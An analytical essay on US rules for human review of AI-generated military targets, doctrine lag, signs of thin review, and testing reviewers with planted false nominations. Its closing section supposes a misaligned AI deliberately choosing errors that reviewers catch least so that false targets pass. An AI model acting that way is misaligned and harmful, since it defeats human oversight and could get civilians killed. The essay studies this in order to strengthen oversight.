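The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defense bill on the day Trump signed the memorandum, and the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. The Senate text draws mostly on a bill that Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced two days earlier and that the Republican majority accepted into the draft.

According to Liang, the Senate committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to specify what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer drop the process by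 signing a new directive.

The records could be the most useful part. If the warehouse turned out to hold flour, investigators could see why the software had identified it as a missile store, though not necessarily how long the captain had looked. The Senate also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If near misses included bad nominations that reviewers rejected, the repository would supply some of the figures needed to estimate how many errors reviewers catch. But it is unclear how far these provisions would apply to software that only makes proposals.

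The committee would rely heavily on DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, to check that systems work as expected. The administration had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning its use in nuclear targeting as well, but the committee left that out. An AI system could therefore propose nuclear targets, provided that a person decided to launch the weapon. Another section, from a bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to study whether using AI erodes essential military skills. A reviewer such as the captain, if he or she no longer practises reading footage, will get worse at noticing when the software has misread it.

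The House version would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves most of the details to the department. In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass. Congress was still working on the annual defense bill in early December, and it isn't clear which provisions will survive.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

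On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. He presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, and said that autonomy had "enormous implications" for doctrine, among other things (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon wants to establish the command by 1 October 2027, but needs legislation to do so. Each service will set up a component of the command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

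So far the Autonomous Warfare Command has no announced role in writing doctrine. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes its approved mission from a memo of 30 November. The mission covers working with industry to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, and "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means destroying things that cost more than the drones do. The memo's deadlines cover implementation guidance, career fields for robotics specialists, talks with Congress and the nomination of a commander by 7 January 2027.

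The command could still gain a doctrine role through the "service-like authorities" Hegseth wants for it, because the services write their own doctrine. The Senate's draft bill proposes a similar robotics command and gives it "doctrine development". But under the 2023 directive, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff develops joint doctrine for autonomous weapons, so somebody would have to divide the work between them. The project's leaders have told colleagues that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act. Doctrine for drones would not automatically cover an officer reviewing a list in a headquarters.

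### Targeting doctrine

The rules closest to the captain's job are in the targeting publications. The chairman's *Target Development Standards*, a 230-page instruction from May 2016, covers the stage at which staff establish what a building is. FAS's *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* quotes a warning, bolded in the original, that failure to exercise "due diligence" can have strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies. Due diligence is a loose standard, but it concerns what staff did to check a target, whereas the directive mostly concerns what a weapon's design and their training allowed them to do.

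The 2018 edition of *Joint Targeting* warns against relying on automation for expertise. It predates the language models in Maven and sets no minimum time for reviewing a single target.

The Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine in April 2026, while Central Command's inquiry into the Minab strike was still under way. It did not publish the edition, and the public learned of it from a Bloomberg report on 25 June. Amoussou (2026) relays the main change in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. Under the existing rules, a human operator initiates each action, while the new text describes possible systems in which AI starts some steps of the process under human supervision. A Joint Staff representative told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on lessons from various operations. A defense official said that the Pentagon's current AI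 tools do not select and strike targets on their own.

The Russian tabloid Life.ru quotes another sentence in translation, saying that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require the armed forces to start using fully autonomous systems. Its headline says that the Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets in future wars. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a technology company's blog post, goes further, saying that the doctrine moves the human from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates.

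Both go beyond the reported wording, in which AI *could* begin some steps and full autonomy *may* become necessary. That wording reads more like preparation for a future change than permission for a present one. Including it in doctrine is still notable, because officers learn from doctrine what the force expects of them. All three accounts depend on Bloomberg, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. None of them mentions guidance in the new edition on how long a person should spend on an AI-generated nomination or how to verify one, though the full text may cover both.

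The Air Force has been more open about its own publication. It released a revised *Targeting* on 1 May 2026, and its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) summarises the changes, which include 50 revised definitions from joint doctrine, recent changes to dynamic targeting, and new requirements for preventing and responding to civilian harm. The newsletter doesn't specify which edition of joint doctrine the Air Force drew on. If it was the April one, the Air Force publicised parts of a document that the Joint Staff had not released.

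The summary of *Targeting* doesn't mention AI. The same newsletter's summary of a publication on countering weapons of mass destruction does, so the Air Force's doctrine writers weren't avoiding the subject. They may have thought AI raised no new question for targeting, or they may have left the matter to the joint text. The additions on civilian harm are welcome, but by then the Pentagon had few people left to carry them out.

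### Texts from other countries

Allied rules are no more exact. Australia adopted a Defence AI Policy in March 2026, but the policy sets out principles and does not yet define an operational standard, according to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. The article describes a commander who has 90 seconds to decide on target recommendations, and must take responsibility for them, although he neither built nor reviewed the system that produced them. It argues that an Australian commander can't borrow a coalition partner's standard, because he answers to Australian law. On that argument, an Australian officer working through a list from Maven in an American headquarters could not rely on an American standard. Taking 20 seconds would not breach the Australian policy, because it contains no standard for the review.

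NATO members agreed in 2021 to use AI with appropriate judgment and care. That wording is almost the same as the Pentagon's and just as hard to breach. Britain's defence ministry said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need human involvement suited to the context. The captain provides some human involvement, and her software doesn't attack anything. China told UN negotiators the same year that it considered an autonomous weapon unacceptable if, among other features, it excluded human intervention throughout and nobody could stop it. A system that waits for a person to click has neither of those features.

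### The 20-second approval under American rules

No court or inspector has ruled on a case like the captain's, so these verdicts are interpretations.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Does a 20-second approval breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethical principles (2020) | Incorporated in the 2023 directive | Arguably, if she exercised no judgment at all |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Latest public version, update overdue | Unclear |
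| "Any lawful use" order (January 2026) | Issued | No, it governs contracts |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | In force | No |
| Senate defense bill | Draft | Probably not, if she could have intervened |
| House defense bill | Draft | No, it only orders a new directive |
| *Target Development Standards* (2016) | Public through FAS | Probably, if it was her job to establish what the building was |
| *Joint Targeting* (2018) | Latest public edition | Yes, if her glance replaced validation |
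| *Joint Targeting* (April 2026) | Unpublished | Unknown |
| Air Force *Targeting* (May 2026) | Released | Unclear, but it builds on joint doctrine |

The 2018 doctrine is stricter than the newer policy texts because it describes steps that somebody has to carry out, including validation. If a board had already validated the warehouse, the captain's 20 seconds would be a final check and would not violate the doctrine. If her click was the only check, the force skipped a required step, and whoever designed the procedure deserves more of the blame than she does. The doctrine permits a much shorter approval for fleeting targets, such as a missile launcher that has just driven out of the building. A commander can also depart from doctrine in exceptional circumstances, which may well include the first day of a war.

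An Israeli analyst who did what the captain does would more clearly breach the standing procedure the IDF describes, because checking an address or the sex of a voice on the phone is not an independent examination of the target. The Israeli rule is easier to break because it assigns a specific task to a specific person.

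## Does written doctrine lag behind practice?

Anyone who opens the latest public edition of *Joint Targeting*, from September 2018, will read that people make the decisions. That is weak reassurance if practice can change while the text stays the same. The argument for not relying on the text goes like this:

1. Under pressure of time and volume, human review can become too thin to catch a machine's errors without anyone changing a rule.
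2. The rules are loose enough that thin review still complies with them.
3. Forces mostly revise their rules after an incident or a political order.
4. Therefore unchanged doctrine is no evidence that delegation has not happened.

The conclusion does not say that delegation has happened. A force with excellent reviewers could publish exactly the same doctrine.

### Thinner review under the same rules

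One good example would prove that human review can weaken without a change in the rules. In 1991 Patriot crews switched to an automatic mode that the Army had originally told them not to use. Israeli officers working from Lavender's lists at first checked the names for errors, but later checked only for a male voice. The rules may have changed in either case, though. Commanders may have ordered the Patriot crews to switch, and the Israeli officers say the army approved the lists. The clearest example would be a cell whose reviewers gradually stopped checking without anyone telling them they could, but that would leave hardly any record.

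Better evidence shows that people can depart from written guidance while it stays in force. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of ten officials who were building AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them said their project's requirements were not aligned with the six tenets for responsible AI in a 2021 Pentagon memo. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten officials' projects were at an early stage, so the proportions mean little. The survey also covered how people build systems, not how officers review targets.

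Forces sometimes use less autonomy than they have bought, which counts against the claim that practice is running ahead of doctrine. The main example is Anduril's Altius drone. When the company announced armed versions in October 2022, it said that Altius had already demonstrated coordinated autonomous strikes and target recognition, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*. A year later, an operator reportedly still had to approve each attack. Just Security gives a similar example, AeroVironment's Switchblade 600. Early versions could pursue a selected target after losing their radio link, but people mostly piloted them until the final dive.

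The restraint may not hold everywhere. In NPR's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024), Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, says that soldiers in Ukraine can program the company's drones before takeoff to look for Russian tanks, and do not have to guide them after launch. He may have been describing what the drones can do rather than how soldiers use them, and the company's chief executive said that the aim was not to take humans out of the loop. But Luckey's selling point was that the drones keep working when the Russians jam radio signals. The heavier the jamming, the harder it is to require an operator to approve each attack, because the operator needs a working link to the drone.

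Altius is also an imperfect comparison for a targeting cell, because designing a drone to wait for approval doesn't ensure that an officer thinks before giving it. Just Security notes that militaries often limit autonomy because of technical weaknesses. Those limits may disappear once engineers fix the weaknesses.

### Loose wording and military lawyers

Under most current American texts, the captain who spends 20 seconds on each nomination breaks no rule, or none clearly. Defenders of the wording could reply that a vague standard can still bind. Drivers owe other people reasonable care, and courts decide case by case what that means, without a statute that lists every careless act. Military lawyers could interpret "appropriate levels of human judgment" in a similar way. They review autonomous weapons before development and fielding, and a lawyer in a targeting cell can object to a strike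 that staff have barely examined. The chairman's legal counsel also reviews each revised joint publication before anyone signs it.

But reasonable care works as a standard partly because injured people sue and courts publish their judgments, while nobody publishes the legal advice given in a targeting cell. Lawyers who review a weapon before fielding see its design and training plan, not how an officer handles the fifteen-hundredth approval. Legal review probably stops some careless approvals, but outsiders can't tell how many. Even a very strict lawyer's refusals would not change the text of the doctrine, so they would not help someone reading it.

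The claim about wording is wrong for some documents. *Joint Targeting* requires someone to validate every target, and the IDF's procedure requires an analyst to examine each one independently, so skipping those steps breaks a rule. The conclusion still holds, because a force can break a rule without rewriting it. Loose wording mainly affects whether anyone has a reason to ask for a revision. A commander may want a rule changed if his staff are breaking it, but he has no reason to ask if they are complying with it.

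### Why forces revise their rules

Some rules change because of incidents or political orders. Commanders put Patriot launchers on standby soon after the Tornado's loss, Central Command tightened its target reviews after the Minab strike, and President Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09.

Doctrine publications seem to be updated periodically more than in response to events. Editions of *Joint Targeting* appeared in 2007, 2013, 2018 and 2026, about six years apart on average, and no obvious incident prompted any of them. The first version of Directive 3000.09 came more than nine years after the Patriot shootdowns.

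In principle, doctrine should follow practice. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025), the manual for doctrine writers, joint doctrine starts from existing capabilities and reflects best practices and "validated lessons learned". A full revision nominally takes 300 days:

- Staff circulate a plan for the revision for 28 days, then settle the comments and sign it.
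- A writing team has 90 days to produce a draft.
- Coordination takes about 120 days, including 60 for the services and commands to comment, and a working group resolves disputes.
- Editors prepare the final text for legal review, approval and signature.

A modest update to doctrine can take 100 days, and urgent changes have a separate procedure. The process used to be slower; NDU Press (2017) described an earlier plan to cut revisions from 17 months to 12. Forces at war may be adapting in cycles as short as 30 days, according to Small Wars Journal (2025), so ten cycles could pass during one nominal revision.

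The wait for a revision to begin can delay doctrine much more than the revision itself. Maven's image-recognition models reached the field in December 2017, and *Joint Targeting* came out nine months later. If that revision took at least the 12 months then planned, work on it began before the models arrived. The next edition came out seven and a half years later, within about two months of the start of the Iran war, which was too soon for a 300-day revision to include the war's lessons. At the usual pace, a full edition would include them around 2032, unless the Joint Staff uses one of the shorter procedures.

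So the claim about incidents and orders is too narrow, but the argument depends only on the point that a change in reviewers' habits doesn't start a revision by itself. Scheduled revisions don't respond to those habits any more than presidential orders do.

### Orders that come before the practice

Some orders call for a practice that doesn't exist yet. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had put a single manager in charge of unmanned systems. Three months later, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, presents the president's June memorandum as an instruction to adopt AI faster. Such orders can warn observers of wider use.

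The Pentagon's January 2026 announcement that it would become an "AI-first" force mostly endorsed existing practice, since Maven had been in use for eight years by then. It is a harder case, though, because the announcement came about seven weeks before the Pentagon began bombing Iran. According to NPR, Hegseth said that month that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", which looks like a warning in hindsight.

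Orders can also wrongly suggest that practice has changed. The new version of Directive 3000.09 is overdue, and the new command still needs legislation. Both of Hegseth's orders mainly concern acquiring and organising unmanned systems, so they are weak evidence of how carefully people will review targets. More machines will mean less careful review only if the number of reviewers doesn't keep up.

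Whether an order leads or lags practice can also depend on whose practice is meant. In *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, Oliverio (2026) reports that Hegseth said when he announced the command, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." The order came well after cheap drones had changed the war in Ukraine, but before American forces had reorganised around them.

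### How practice gets into doctrine

Research on military innovation includes many examples of practice preceding doctrine. *Tactical Innovation in the Military* (Greco, 2025) credits small-unit leaders in Iraq with working out new counterinsurgency tactics between 2005 and 2007. In Afghanistan, a Marine named Floyd Holley, tired of searching for bombs with useless metal detectors and his bare hands, built a sickle-like tool from bamboo, duct tape and a scythe, which the Marine Corps then mass-produced. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that innovation from below does not create lasting change and that senior leaders have to drive it. The two views are compatible, since Holley invented the tool himself but it spread through the Marine Corps' adoption of it.

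Delegation to AI probably takes longer to reach a manual than a tool like Holley's, which others could copy and which had an obvious benefit. A reviewer who has started clicking through AI recommendations faster has nothing to show others and some reason not to mention it.

*Machine Failing* describes a closer parallel. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer lost precision when it ran for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Doctrine writers can easily be just as unaware of what normal use has become.

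Doctrine can also run ahead of experience. *History Is Better Than Doctrine* compares American manuals from the beginning and end of the Second World War. In 1940 the Army had just adopted portable radios, semi-automatic rifles and anti-tank guns. Hardly anyone had used them, so the manual writers speculated. A few years later, writers with combat experience turned what they had learned into rules. The 2025 manual allows for both kinds of doctrine, since joint publications may now include chapters on emerging practices and future challenges. The April 2026 targeting doctrine reportedly includes a passage about possible systems in which AI starts some steps, which sounds more like the speculative manuals of 1940.

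Summers points out that militaries eventually developed doctrine and norms for chemical and nuclear weapons. He thinks AI will be harder to regulate, because a state can ban a physical weapon more easily than a judgment that has become part of a process.

### Comparing the dates

Israel's radar-hunting Harpy drone dates from the early 1990s, about twenty years before the United States had a policy on autonomous weapons. That is a long gap, but it is between an Israeli capability and an American rule. Governments may also have felt little urgency, because a transmitting radar in a war zone is usually military.

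Russia's V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that searches for a target and dives into it. Ukrainian military intelligence first noticed it at an event in Kazan in September 2024 and published details on 9 June 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Just Security dates its deployment to February 2025 and says it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. But a person can also fly it remotely, as Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out, so a wreck doesn't show whether a person or the software chose the target. Calibre Defence thinks the software could recognise a howitzer but would struggle with the civilian vehicles that both armies use near the front.

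Ukraine's own drones increasingly use terminal guidance, software that steers the last part of an attack. Ukrainian companies sell it as a separate product that works on many kinds of drone, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. In Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then correct their course without a radio signal, prioritise targets and detonate. The operators' role was closer to launching a fire-and-forget missile than to rubber-stamping a machine's decision. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* likewise finds that drones with machine learning still generally need an operator to identify the target. Units can add the software one drone at a time, so the change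 has no single date.

The table sets these systems beside the main cases. "Rule" includes any written order, policy or doctrine.

| Case | Practice changed | Rule changed | Gap | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Early 1990s (capability only) | November 2012 (American policy) | About 20 years | Practice |
| Patriot's automatic mode | 1991 | March 2003 | 12 years | Practice |
| Patriot's authority to fire | April 2003 | April 2003 | None or hours | Rule |
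| Maven's image recognition | December 2017 | April 2026, perhaps earlier | Up to 8 years | Practice |
| Altius | No change reported | No change reported | None | Neither |
| Gaza, strikes on junior militants | October 2023 | 7 October 2023 | Hours or days | Rule |
| Gaza, checks on Lavender's lists | About late October 2023 | Unknown | Undatable | Unknown |
| V2U | February 2025, by Ukraine's account | Unknown | Undatable | Unknown |
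| Ukrainian terminal guidance | By June 2025 | Unknown | Undatable | Unknown |
| Pace of American targeting in Iran | 28 February 2026 | Later in 2026 | Under ten months | Practice |
| AI that starts targeting steps | Not reported | April 2026 | Still open | Rule |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Due by October 2027 | Order of September 2026 | About a year | Rule |

Several entries depend on judgment. The Patriot gap is measured to the order that put launchers on standby. If the Army formally dropped its guidance against automatic mode before crews switched to it in 1991, the case should instead count as one where doctrine changed before practice. The Maven gap is measured without counting the 2018 doctrine's general warning about automation as a rule about Maven.

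Practice came before the written rule in four entries and after it in four. The tie isn't meaningful, because Patriot appears on both sides and counting each Israeli order on civilian harm separately would give the rules a clear lead. The entries also can't establish a typical lag, since they include only three long gaps, one of which compares two different countries.

The table does support some smaller claims. Rules can change within hours when commanders want them to, but practice can apparently also run about a decade ahead of them. The Patriot case suggests that even an easily changed document can lag for years. An order to put launchers on standby takes little time to write, but nobody issued it until two airmen had died.

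### Unseen successes and secret rules

Failures reach the public much more often than sound reviews do, so the cases may be unrepresentative. The Patriot crews who reportedly held their fire in 2003, for example, are known only through one reporter's anonymous sources. Suppose ten of a hundred headquarters with targeting software have stopped reviewing its proposals properly, and most fatal mistakes happen in those ten. If journalists investigate three of the mistakes, they may find inadequate review in all three, and a reader could easily conclude that it is normal.

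This is a good reason not to say how common delegation is. It doesn't make doctrine good evidence of practice, since the ninety careful headquarters and the ten careless ones all work under the same text. Some failures also stay hidden, especially where a force doesn't check whom it has killed, as officers reported of some strikes in Gaza.

Secret rules are a stronger objection to the idea that doctrine lags. Israel changed its limits on civilian deaths on the first day of the war, but outsiders learned the details from the New York Times about 14 months later. Anyone reading only the public texts in 2023 would have thought that practice was running ahead of the rules, when the rules had changed first. The American joint doctrine of April 2026 likewise went unreported for about two months.

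If the secret rules have kept pace with practice, some of what looks like de facto delegation is deliberate. That would matter greatly in deciding who is responsible, but it would also make public doctrine even less useful to outsiders trying to detect delegation.

### How much unchanged doctrine tells a reader

"No evidence" is still a little too strong. Suppose a reader thinks a force is as likely as not to have begun delegating in practice, and that new editions of its doctrine appear every 76 months, roughly the average for *Joint Targeting*, and take ten months to produce. Assume, generously, that the writers always notice and record delegation.

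A year after a force began delegating to AI, its doctrine would mention the change only if a revision had begun in the first two months. The chance of that is 2 in 76, or about 3 percent, so about 97 percent of delegating forces would still have their old text. For a reader who initially thought delegation was 50 percent likely, seeing no change in the doctrine would lower that estimate to about 49 percent.

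After a little more than seven years, every delegating force would have issued a new edition, so a text that still didn't mention delegation would rule it out. But this generously assumes that writers always record delegation. If they recorded it only half the time, the probability that the force delegates would fall to 33 percent. If they recorded it one time in ten, the probability would be about 47 percent, slightly below the initial 50 percent.

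Written doctrine seems to catch up with informal delegation to AI closer to one time in ten than every time. Few officers would state in a manual that reviewers no longer check the AI's output, and if the existing wording already permits a cursory review, nobody needs to add anything. Faster revisions would therefore help less than one might expect, because the Joint Staff could publish a new edition every year and still leave the change out.

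### Which documents lag, which lead and which carry no signal

Doctrine publications and standing policies such as Directive 3000.09 usually lag behind practice. When either describes a practice, it is useful confirmation, but it may come years late. Passages about future systems can precede practice, but readers can't tell from them when the practice will arrive or whether it will.

Public orders to buy systems, create commands or speed up adoption tend to precede changes in practice by months. They are a better guide to how much software a force will use than to how well people will check it, and some have no effect.

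Rules of engagement and orders delegating strike authority change at about the same time as practice, or shortly before it. Among written sources, they would probably give the best warning of a change if outsiders could read them, but the public usually learns nothing from them until someone leaks them.

Broad standards such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" provide almost no information about how much militaries delegate to AI in practice, even when they are public. The same is true of official assurances that a human makes the final decision.

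Procedures revised after an accident lag behind practice, but they can show what happened in the past. For example, Central Command's new checks for inconsistent intelligence are a fairly good guide to what its reviewers were missing in February.

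## Earlier signs of delegation and what they warn of

Less thorough review leaves evidence long before anyone edits a manual. If the captain who reviews the flour warehouse takes on more nominations, spends less time on each and stops rejecting any, her unit's software could record all three changes the same day. Outsiders can see few of these records, and a unit that wanted to look careful could distort most of them.

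| Sign | What a change would show | Who holds the data | Is any public? | How a unit could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations per reviewer | Less time available for each target | Headquarters | Totals of targets, seldom the number of reviewers | Count everyone in the room as a reviewer |
| Review time | The most attention a target can have received | Headquarters, perhaps the vendor | Only through whistleblowers | Leave files open on the screen |
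| Override rate | Whether reviewers ever refuse | Headquarters, perhaps the vendor | Apparently not | Reject duplicates and obvious mistakes |
| Cuts to review staff | Fewer people who could object | Personnel and budget offices | Often, through budgets and leaks | Keep the posts but leave them empty |
| Software defaults | How doubtful a target may be and still appear | Vendor and programme office | Almost never | Change a setting further upstream |
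| Training hours | Whether reviewers have had a chance to learn the system's errors | Schools and units | Some totals | Count attendance |
| Contract terms | Uses that the buyer wants to keep open | Pentagon and supplier | Mainly when they quarrel | Permit anything "lawful", then loosen policy |
| Incident reports | Errors that got through or nearly did | Commands | A few, usually late | Investigate less |

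The best-known staffing figure comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 in Iraq in 2003, according to the Georgetown University study *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Output per person therefore rose a hundredfold, but many of the 2,000 presumably moved data around, so the number of targets per reviewer may have risen much less.

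Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If a cell of 20 people divided that many recommendations among themselves and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. Nobody has reported a cell working this way. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) says the same remark was about "targeting decisions", which would be a very different claim.

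The Pentagon could probably calculate review times and override rates easily. Operators approve or disapprove targets by clicking in Maven's Target Workbench, according to Hvylya, and software that registers a click can also store the time. Yet when Stanley testified to Congress in May, he gave figures for users, targets and speed, but not rejections. An override rate is hard to interpret by itself, but one that falls to almost nothing while the volume rises would justify an inspection.

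Staff cuts were the most visible warning before the Minab strike. Just Security dates the steep decline in civilian-harm resources to early 2025, about a year before the strike. The administration also wanted to close the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence but needed Congress to change the law first, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Observers could have foreseen that fewer people would be left to object to a bad target, but they could not have known where that target would be.

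Software defaults are much harder to track. Officers described lower thresholds for Lavender on slow days, but no published document records the change. Publishing the threshold would help only a little because, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out, a classifier can be wrong even when its confidence score is high.

The available training figures mostly concern software other than Maven. Stanley said that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for AI tools, had 1.2 million users and that more than 30,000 people had received training, about one user in 40. Most of those users presumably don't review targets. Congress could ask for the same ratio for Maven, although hours of instruction are a weak measure of whether someone can spot an error.

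Some civilian regulators instead require a minimum amount of recent practice. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before returning to duty. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. A similar rule could require the captain to identify a minimum number of targets without the software's help.

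### A strike that Central Command could not trace

Incident reports should be the easiest place to find out whether AI contributed to a mistake. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's image recognition had helped find the targets. The military eventually accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

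In 2026, when Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a Central Command spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 Moore had described. Both statements can be true, because investigators will find no indication of AI if nobody recorded where it contributed, but in that case the first statement is very weak evidence that AI wasn't used.

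Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, concluded that the military was not keeping a record of its targeting assessments, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). That may go too far, since Central Command said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting and so presumably had some record of it. The files may describe the target and the expected damage without naming the software that found the target. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and says they have not so far covered the technology used to choose targets.

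Recording it should not be difficult. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If that disclosure stayed attached when staff copied the product into a target folder, an investigator could find it years later. Shabibi writes that the number of Maven-aided American strikes in Iraq and Syria remains classified, but if Central Command's second statement is right, a reliable number may not exist.

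Congress is considering several fixes. The Senate's proposed incident repository would collect failures and near misses, but few of the Senate proposals specifically require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on a system, according to Just Security. A House bill introduced in July by Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Commanders could comply only if they knew which targets AI had generated, so the bill would indirectly require the missing record. Verification would not have saved the school in Minab if the non-AI source had been the same outdated database.

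### Planting false targets

Better records would show how much reviewing people do. To find out how many errors they catch, a force could plant some and count.

Airports already test baggage screeners with fake threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that projects pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of real luggage. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was fake. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. The paper also investigates whether planted items make people better at finding rare targets.

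A targeting cell could run the test like this:

1. A team outside the cell writes false nominations. One might label the flour warehouse a missile store and attach footage in which a careful reviewer could see the sacks.
2. The software mixes them into the ordinary queue at different hours, and blocks them from leaving the cell so that an approval can never reach a weapon.
3. The team records whether reviewers approve or reject each one.
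4. It also investigates a sample of the real nominations, to find out how many good ones the reviewers reject.

If the team adds five false nominations a day to the captain's list of 1,000, it will have 100 results after 20 days. If reviewers reject 60 of the false nominations, they plausibly catch between 50 and 69 percent of errors of that kind.

The team could get its answer in a day by planting 100 fake errors at once, but the result would probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people miss more targets when targets are rare, for example when they appear in 2 percent of cases instead of 50. A reviewer who gets a fake every few minutes will be more suspicious than one who gets a real error once a shift.

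The fakes also have to be hard to spot. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which AI reviewers checked academic papers containing 100 planted errors, ten in each paper. The first errors were so basic that the test soon became too easy for the models. Making harder ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, such as removing the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. In a target folder, the equivalent might be footage with no date, or a file that omits an analyst's note about a new wall around a school.

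A reviewer can also notice a problem without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts expressed disagreement with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the output was wrong (21 percent of cases) than when it was correct (17 percent). To assess human review, a force should therefore count the strikes that reviewers stop rather than the doubts they record.

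If 100 of the 1,000 nominations in the captain's cell were wrong, and the cell rejected nominations at the same rates as those experts disagreed, it would stop 44 bad strikes, approve the other 56 and reject 90 good targets. A commander would dislike all three numbers, which may be one reason to avoid the test.

Other reasons for caution are stronger. A fake that escaped from the cell could kill someone, so the block in step 2 would need its own testing, and a person with the list of fakes would need to watch outgoing orders. Fakes would also take reviewers' time, though five in 1,000 would take about half a percent. An enemy could use a published catch rate to judge how well a decoy might work, so Congress might have to receive the figure in private. A unit could still cheat by warning its reviewers or asking for easy fakes. The Pentagon's operational testing office could write the fakes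 instead, if it survives the proposed budget cut that Liang reports.

### Errors that a system chooses

So far the errors have been accidents. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might deliberately make errors that serve those aims. Reviewers who miss many accidental errors would be even less likely to catch deliberate ones.

Suppose three kinds of error are equally common, and reviewers catch 90 percent of wrong addresses, 50 percent of outdated images and 10 percent of false claims that fit everything else on the screen. Half of all accidental errors would then get past review. A system acting to get a false target approved would use only false claims that fit, and 90 percent of those would get past review.

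In general, if a share *p* of errors is of a given kind and reviewers catch a share *c* of that kind, then:

- share of accidental errors that pass = the sum of p·(1 − c) over all kinds
- share that passes if a system always uses the kind reviewers catch least = 1 − (the lowest *c*)

An average can't be lower than its lowest component, so choosing errors never makes them easier to catch. The gap between the average and the lowest component is small if reviewers are about equally good at catching every kind of error. It is large for a reviewer like the captain, who reliably checks the address against the no-strike list and little else.

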